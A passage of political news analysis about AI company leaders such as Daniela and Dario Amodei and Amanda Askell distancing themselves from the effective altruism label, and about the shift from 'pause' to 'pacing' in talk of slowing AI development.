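Few leaders of AI companies call themselves effective altruists, but most of them had dropped or avoided the label before the attacks. Daniela Amodei had distanced herself from it in 2025. The philosopher Amanda Askell, who helps to write the principles on which Anthropic trains Claude, had said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November. Bankman-Fried's fraud had already damaged the movement's reputation, and it had few supporters in either party. A former Biden official, quoted in Politico and then in Transformer, said that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

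The language of slowing down had also changed earlier. In July, Altman avoided the word "deceleration", and the employees' statement used "pacing" in its title. "Pacing" suggests an intention to reach the goal, which makes it easier for a company to use than "pause".

Since September, Amodei has talked more about what AI could do for people, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential. Trump's attack on him may not be the reason, because Amodei had already written at length about the benefits, and a company about to sell shares would want him to mention them anyway. By contrast, some of the most senior safety researchers now say in public that AI could kill everyone. Nobody seems to have asked the staff of AI companies how they describe themselves, before the attacks or since. Dropping the name "effective altruist" gives little protection.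 Amodei had told interviewers that he wasn't one, but the memo in the White House still counted him among the movement's builders.
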